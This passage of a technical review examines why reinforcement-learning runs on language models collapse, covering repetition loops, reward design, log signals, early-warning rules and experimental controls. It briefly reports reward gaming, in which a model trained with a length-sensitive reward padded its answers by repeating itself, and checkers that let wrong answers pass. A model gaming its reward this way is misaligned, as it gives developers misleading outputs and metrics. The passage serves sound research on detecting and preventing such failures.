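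This pressure is weak on hard questions. If the non-looping responses are right only 2% of the time, a looping response has an average advantage of −0.12, and 89% of groups of eight contain no right answer and so give no signal. Yet most models loop most often on hard questions. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

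In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) trained three small models with a correctness-only reward as a control for a reward that also considered length. Each model saw 2,000 mathematics problems five times. With the correctness-only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average response over three benchmarks shrank from 7,710 to 5,674 tokens, while accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.0%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's responses shrank from 1,681 to 844 tokens, and accuracy rose by one point.

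Average response lengths do not distinguish loops from other padding, but a few loops could explain much of the drop. On AIME, the Qwen model's average fell from 3,923 to 1,643 tokens. If 8% of its original responses had run to the limit of 32,768 tokens and the rest had averaged 1,400, the original average would have been about 3,900.

For the reward to work this way, truncated responses must stay in the training batch. *DAPO* suggested leaving them out to avoid punishing sound reasoning for its length. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *rStar2-Agent* while training a 14-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with Python. The share of overlong responses rose. Many of them were repetitive, and there was no negative signal to discourage them. When the researchers kept truncated responses in the batch and scored them as failures, the model quickly shortened its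 responses after each rise in the truncation rate.

But the correction can come too late to prevent a drop in accuracy. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on long worked solutions, then trained them with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token window, and training accuracy dropped, at times almost to zero. The share of overlong responses then levelled off below 100%, so the lost rewards did eventually limit its growth.

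The original GRPO gives each token less weight in a longer response, so it penalizes each repeated token in a long loop only weakly. Weighting all tokens equally strengthens the penalty, but long failed responses then dominate the negative updates. This happened in MiniMax-M1's training before the ends of its responses turned into garbled text. Neither weighting penalizes a loop that follows an accepted answer.

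A critic could in theory help training penalize repetition more precisely. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.5 during sound reasoning and 0.05 once the text starts repeating, and the final reward is 0. With PPO's λ well below 1, the drop in predicted reward gives a strongly negative advantage to the tokens where the loop begins. With λ = 1, the tokens before the loop get an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, while those inside it get only 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. So a critic that detects repetition isn't enough to make training discourage the repeated tokens.

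A correctness reward gives no credit for repetition. In Luo and colleagues' distillation runs, by contrast, the reward for each token depended on how much more probability the teacher model assigned it than the student did. After the collapse, the average advantage of repetitive tokens was four to nine times that of other tokens, so training reinforced the repetition.

### Penalties and filters

Generation software often has its own repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This does not reliably prevent loops. Duan and colleagues used a mild penalty with every open model, and the 62% loop rate on LoopBench occurred despite it. In RLVR, such a penalty also changes the sampler's token probabilities, so they no longer match the trainer's unless the trainer applies the same adjustment.

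Adding a repetition penalty to the reward makes most sense when another part of the reward encourages length. After their runs with the simple reward, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that gave shorter correct answers more credit and penalized longer wrong answers less. They wanted longer reasoning on questions the model could not yet solve. With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", which they used as a sign of trying another approach, became rarer.

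A penalty on repeated n-grams reduced the padding. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves, with a discount that limited its effect on earlier text. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a token 100 places before the repetition receives 37% of the penalty, and one 1,000 places before receives almost none. The model trained with the penalty gave shorter responses and scored higher on benchmarks than the one trained without it. Because the length reward had encouraged the padding, this result does not show that a plain correctness reward also needs a penalty.

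*MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lowers a response's reward by the share of its tokens inside a detected loop. A loop that starts a fifth of the way through and continues to the end lowers the reward by 0.8, while one that starts at 90% lowers it by 0.1. The penalty is at most 1, so a correct response never scores below a wrong one.

The penalty also changes the advantages of responses that do not loop. For example, a group of eight might have three correct responses and five wrong ones, with two of the wrong ones losing 0.8 for looping.

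| Response | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.29 | +1.16 |
| Wrong, no loop | −0.77 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, with loop | −0.77 | −1.37 |

With the penalty, training discourages loops almost twice as strongly but ordinary mistakes only a third as strongly. The penalty could provide a signal in groups where every answer is wrong, but Li and colleagues discard those groups before applying it. The penalty therefore has no effect on questions the model never solves, where loops may be most common. In their comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME rose more steadily with the penalty than without it.

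Penalizing length instead of repetition requires no repetition detector, but it can lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues' full method rewards correct answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer found so far for the same question. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, it shortened average responses by 18% to 31% and lowered average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.3 points. These losses come from rewarding brevity, so they do not show how a penalty on repetition alone would affect accuracy.

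Shang and colleagues found more direct evidence of that drawback. Their system generated 32 responses per question and kept 16 for training, favoring correct ones with few tool errors. When they made the system less likely to keep correct responses that contained repeated n-grams, benchmark scores fell. They found that some of the flagged responses contained useful checks, such as running two similar pieces of code with different inputs to verify a result.

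They abandoned the filter and based the reward on the final answer alone. When a detector is part of the reward, its false alarms teach the model not to check its work. A detector can still be useful for monitoring, where someone can dismiss a false alarm after a minute of reading.

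## How collapse is detected and predicted

Besides repetition, training software commonly logs seven signals. Each can reveal some kinds of failure and misses others.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | A fall in the share of answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
| Reward spread within groups | Groups that give no signal | Whether a uniform group is all right or all wrong |
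| Entropy | Samples becoming alike, or token choices becoming random | Whether the common answer is right |
| KL divergence from the reference | Unusually large changes in the policy | Whether a change helped, and slow drift if the reference moves too |
| Gradient norm (the size of the gradient) | Very large updates, or almost none | Steady updates in a bad direction |
| Answer length | Loops, truncation, or answers that shrink to almost nothing | Wrong answers of normal length |
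| Held-out accuracy | Lost ability on similar questions | Errors shared with the training checker, and lost variety |

Training reward can hold steady while a model gets worse. The practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose reward stayed near 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. That reward had several components, but a binary reward from a faulty checker can hide a decline in the same way.

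A lack of signal is also easy to misread. One of Verma's runs, with a 32-billion-parameter model, had zero loss on 70% of its steps because every group in them was uniform, but the model still learned from the other steps. The Advantage Collapse Rate, which measures the share of uniform groups, is most useful alongside the average reward, which shows whether those groups are mostly right or mostly wrong.

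Many trainers scale down any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, often 1.0. The log should record the norm before this happens, because afterwards a spike to 5 and a spike to 500 look the same.

Held-out accuracy is the closest measure of what developers care about, but it is noisy on small test sets. For an accuracy near 50%, Verma gives a 95% margin of error of ±16.3 points with 36 questions, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. One checkpoint of the search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from the quiz set TriviaQA and 55.6% on 500. Such drops are likely when a checkpoint is chosen because it had the best of many noisy scores.

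The signals are more informative together. If reward is flat and most groups are uniform, the questions are probably too hard or too easy. If reward is flat but groups are mixed, the run may just need more time. If reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, Verma advises stopping the run and auditing the reward.

### A failed run, step by step

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in unusual detail. They trained models for deep research, which means searching for information over several turns and then writing a long answer. A judge model decided whether an answer met each requirement in a rubric, and the reward was the share of requirements met rather than a binary pass or fail.

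In each round of training, the current model wrote new rubrics and then trained on them with GRPO, using four answers per question. The next round started from the resulting model. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three rounds, but they continued to a fifth with Qwen3-30B-A3B to see what would go wrong.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
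| Average training reward | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Research benchmarks | 50.8 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 22.7 | Unusable |
| Lowest entropy | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Final KL loss | 0.310 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Late gradient norm | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Scores of 0 or at least 0.99 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 19.5% | 24.9% | 76.7% |

In round 5, entropy dropped to 0.69 by step 4. At step 20, a single very large update moved the policy by 0.105 in KL divergence, and the policy loss reached −0.37, more than twice the magnitude of the lowest value in round 4. From step 21 until the run ended at step 70, the policy loss was exactly zero and the gradient norm was about 0.003, compared with about 0.15 before the crash. The KL penalty then pulled the model back toward its reference, and the KL loss fell from 0.74 to 0.055. This was the lowest final value of any round,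 so the final KL value alone would not have revealed the crash.

Mei and colleagues say the gradient disappeared because all four answers to a question had become nearly identical and so received equal rewards. The final entropy of 1.27 fits poorly with that explanation because it is higher than in round 1. The researchers also report random tokens and stray Korean text in the larger model's output. Varied but worthless answers would also remove the gradient if they all scored zero. More than half of all scores must have been zero, since the average reward was 0.19 and 76.7% of scores were at the extremes.

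The model had already failed in round 4, but most routine signals did not show it. Training reward was the highest of any round, entropy never fell below 0.87, and the gradient norm was about the same as in round 3. Only the benchmark scores collapsed, and the model wrote coherent but off-topic text. Final KL loss had fallen from round to round because the reference for each round was the previous round's model, not the original one.

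Entropy would have been a misleading warning sign. Mei and colleagues suggest that a minimum entropy below 0.70 means the rubrics are too narrow, but that rule flags all three usable rounds and misses round 4.

They prefer to watch the share of extreme scores, meaning scores of 0 or at least 0.99, and to stop training when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value. This rule would have stopped the 30-billion-parameter model at round 3, one round before its benchmark scores collapsed. They say the rule also works for a 14-billion-parameter model, but their figures for that model imply a share of only about 6% in round 3, too low to trigger the rule as written. The measure is also useless with a binary reward, because every score is then 0 or 1. The closest substitute is the share of uniform groups.

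### A rule that fired before three collapses

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that an alarm can precede a collapse. Wang used GRPO to train Qwen3 agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, for 150 steps with 32 attempts per step. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. In the runs that collapsed, it also received a small bonus for predicting its next observation, so the reward was not purely binary.

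This small bonus was dangerous because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a simplified example, all four attempts at a task fail and one earns a bonus of 0.1. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.043, so that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A bonus of 0.01 gives the same advantages. When every attempt fails, the agent therefore learns mainly to be predictable, which is easiest when it does nothing new. All eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs that kept both the bonus and the division collapsed. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse.

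A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent looked healthy by several measures. In a replay, it made invalid moves only 0.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for a healthy agent, and it always formatted its predictions correctly. But 93% of its actions repeated the previous one, compared with 21% for the healthy agent. Entropy recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52 after the collapse, whereas in one successful run it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%.

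Because entropy alone would have raised false alarms, Wang combined three conditions. The alarm sounds once a run has met all of them:

- entropy has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 95%;
- the average attempt has lasted at least 95% of the maximum length, which is 47.5 of 50 moves.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, froze them, and applied the rule once to 14 other runs. It fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before the three collapses in that set. It also fired on one of the 11 runs that did not collapse. That run later scored 38.6% in a larger evaluation, slightly below the matching baseline's 42.9%, so the rule may have detected a real weakness.

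The result is encouraging but rests on few runs. Even if the runs were independent, three detections out of three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in 11 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 41%. The runs were not independent, however. The three that collapsed all used the same kind of reward in the same environment, with a different group size or bonus, and two of the healthy runs had helped suggest the rule. Wang did not score the rule on five collapses that occurred after the evaluation date.

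The rule also covers only one kind of failure. When Wang used a separate loss term to train an 8-billion-parameter agent to write correct predictions, two of three runs collapsed. In one of them, responses shrank from 179 to 36 tokens per move and attempts did not reach the maximum length, so the rule does not apply. It does not apply to ordinary mathematics training either, where the model makes no such predictions.

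The lead times may also overstate how long someone has to act. Wang measured them to the point where success stayed at or below 6.5%, but the decline began well before that. In the main run with a 4-billion-parameter model, success began to decline around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Reducing the bonus to zero before the decline saved a run, while reducing it more slowly did not. Changing the normalisation 70 steps after success first reached zero produced no recovery in the next 50 steps.

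### A practitioner's dashboard

Verma claims more broadly that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. Verma recommends a dashboard with five panels: entropy, the mean and standard deviation of reward, KL divergence, gradient norm and the rate of badly formatted output. The suggested starting thresholds are an entropy below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps and a KL divergence above about 0.5, with gradients clipped at a norm of 1.0.

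This is useful experience from a series of runs on one or a few GPUs, but Verma does not report how many failures the thresholds caught or how many healthy runs they would have stopped. Some of the failures listed in the book also leave no time for a warning. For example, one wrong clipping value makes the loss invalid on the first step.

The entropy threshold works poorly on runs from other studies. It would probably have stopped Jin and colleagues' GRPO run, which tripled its accuracy on AIME 2024 and ended with an entropy of 0.02. It would have missed Mei and colleagues' fifth round, in which entropy never fell below 0.69. The format panel would have missed Wang's collapsed agent, whose formatting was better than a healthy agent's. However, Verma describes the thresholds as starting points and advises measuring what is normal for each system.

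### Can logged curves reveal a failing run?

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested prediction on a much larger and more varied collection of runs. The study matched each of 100 failed runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with two healthy runs from the same source. The failures were surges in KL divergence, collapses in reward, jumps in loss that did not recover, and invalid numbers.

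In one test, Zhao and colleagues gave each monitor a section of the log that covered 10% of the run's planned length and ended shortly before the failure. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a failing run above a healthy one, where 50% is chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 73% when the section ended 2% of the run before the failure. Four language models scored 57% to 67% when it ended 10% before. For reward collapses, the best numerical detector's score fell from 81% at the moment of failure to 53% when the section ended 30% before.

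In another test, closer to real monitoring, each monitor checked a run up to four times, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Sudden rise in loss | 17% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% |
| Boosted decision trees on curve statistics | 41% |

A KL threshold caught 51%, but that figure is inflated, because a KL criterion defined 38 of the failures in the first place.

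Stopping runs automatically on these alarms would have wasted more computing than it saved. With the decision trees, stopping would have saved 20% of the average failed run's budget and lost 17% of the average healthy run's. Over 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, that is 20 full runs' worth of computing saved and 34 lost. Failures would have to make up about 46% of all runs for the savings to equal the losses.

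### Do these findings conflict?

Wang mostly tested something different from Zhao and colleagues. Wang looked for a known failure in a familiar system, using the accuracy of the agent's predictions, a signal tied to the cause of that failure. Zhao and colleagues tested whether general-purpose monitors could detect many kinds of failure in unfamiliar runs. One failure could well be predictable even if failures in general are not.

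The studies also differed in timing. In a 150-step run, Wang's lead times of 13, 53 and 73 steps are 9%, 35% and 49% of the run. Zhao and colleagues excluded failures in the first 14% of a run, so their results provide little evidence about the earliest collapses. With at most four checks per run, they could also have missed a brief warning.

Verma's claim is harder to reconcile with the forecasting study because it concerns most failures and relies on ordinary logs. Someone who knows a system well may notice more than a general monitor, but warning signs are also easier to find when you already know that a run failed. The claim of 30 to 100 steps is a reason to watch these panels, but estimating how well they work would require a count of healthy runs that showed the same signs.

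Lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, because even a random alarm can come long before a collapse. If a 150-step run collapses at step 130, an alarm at a random step comes before the collapse 87% of the time, with an average lead of about 65 steps in those cases. Wang's rule did much better than chance on its own test set because it rarely fired on healthy runs.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of repetitive text, compares probes' alarms on individual responses with random alarms. Probes on a Mistral model detected 99% of failures, but the alarm came before the loop began in fewer than half of them. In the same test, probes on Llama and Apertus models gave alarms before most loops began. The study covers single responses, not training runs, but the comparison with random alarms would also suit alarms for training runs.

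Other early measures include He and colleagues' Model Collapse Step, which estimates which models will gain most from RLVR, and Huang and colleagues' Mirrored Entanglement Index, which tracks concentration on one strategy. Neither has a measured false-alarm rate for predicting when an ordinary RLVR run will fail.

### How much runs differ by chance

Two runs with the same settings can differ because the random seed affects details such as the order of the questions and the sampled answers. When training stays healthy, the differences are often small. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three GRPO runs on mathematics had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on code, and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three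 nearly identical runs of a coding agent scored within about two points of each other, and much of that difference was evaluation noise.

Near a collapse, runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different results. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Two of four GRPO runs ended at 7.7% and the other two at 43% to 47%, so the mean of 26.4% is not close to any of them. Of Wang's three 8-billion-parameter runs with the separate loss term, two ended at zero and one at 72.4%. One of the two that ended at zero had led all three at step 40, with 71.9%.

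Side effects of training can vary more than accuracy does. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's actions depended on its written reasoning. With an accuracy reward, the effect ranged from −0.07 to +0.11 across three seeds. That spread was larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared.

Some collapses depend little on chance. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studied training in which the sampler's weights lag behind the trainer's. At each learning rate that led to collapse, three seeds of a Llama model collapsed in the same batch of answers, probably because a consistent push in one direction drove the collapse and sampling noise hardly affected it. Gradients also became more alike shortly before each collapse, so their similarity is a promising signal for this kind of failure.

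### A sound test of early stability

Experimenters should define collapse before they start. One workable definition is that held-out accuracy stays at least 10 points below its earlier peak for three evaluations in a row, with 500 questions in each. The definition affects any claim about warning time. In Wang's main run, an alarm at step 40 would have come 5 steps before the decline began and 45 steps before success reached zero.

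The number of seeds depends on the question. To detect a difference Δ in average accuracy between two methods, Verma uses the standard formula

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where *n* is the number of runs per method and σ the standard deviation between seeds. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With Verma's σ of 5 points, a five-point difference needs 16 runs per method, a three-point difference 44 and a two-point difference 98. With a σ of 0.5, as in the steadiest runs above, four runs are roughly enough for a one-point difference.

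That formula does not apply to the risk of collapse. If a method fails in 20% of runs, three runs with different seeds will all succeed 51% of the time. It takes 29 runs without a collapse to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Small comparisons between methods are weak evidence for the same reason. In the Countdown experiment, GRPO collapsed in two of four runs, while training with an adaptive choice of questions collapsed in none of four. If the methods were equally risky, both collapses would still occur in the GRPO runs 21% of the time. Few teams can afford 29 large runs, so it is more realistic to measure failure rates on small models.

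Each method should get the same computing budget, including any answers it generates and then discards. Scores should come from training steps chosen in advance. Plesner and colleagues score their noise experiments this way, averaging two evaluations per run rather than picking the best checkpoint. They note that their error bars cover variation between seeds on one fixed set of problems, but not the uncertainty from choosing different problems.

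A second verifier, preferably one that makes different mistakes from the training checker, should score the held-out answers. Two programs that look for the same answer marker would miss the same errors. People should then read the answers on which the verifiers disagree, along with a random sample and some of the longest responses. If a reader finds no false passes among 100 randomly chosen passing answers, the rate of false passes is probably below 3%.

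Two control runs help to explain an early gain. One uses a format-only reward, as Xin and colleagues did. The other, a version of the random-reward test, shuffles the checker's rewards among the answers to each question. This keeps the share of uniform groups the same, but the rewards no longer indicate which answers are right.

Runs also need to be long enough. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which compares several rewards, four of the models scored between 7.3 and 73.2 on the programming test HumanEval after one pass over the data. Most of that gap came from how quickly each had learned the response format, and by the fifth pass, scores on code were similar. The time needed to see a collapse can depend on the learning rate. The asynchronous study's formula predicts a collapse at about 320 updates for a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and about 160 for twice that rate. A comparison that ended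 at 200 updates would make the lower rate look safe, although it had only delayed the collapse.

Experimenters should test a collapse alarm on new runs, including some that fail for different reasons than the runs used to design it. They should fix its thresholds beforehand, count false alarms, and compare it with alarms that go off at random, equally often. To find out whether its warnings are useful, they could intervene in a random half of the runs that trigger the alarm and let the others continue.
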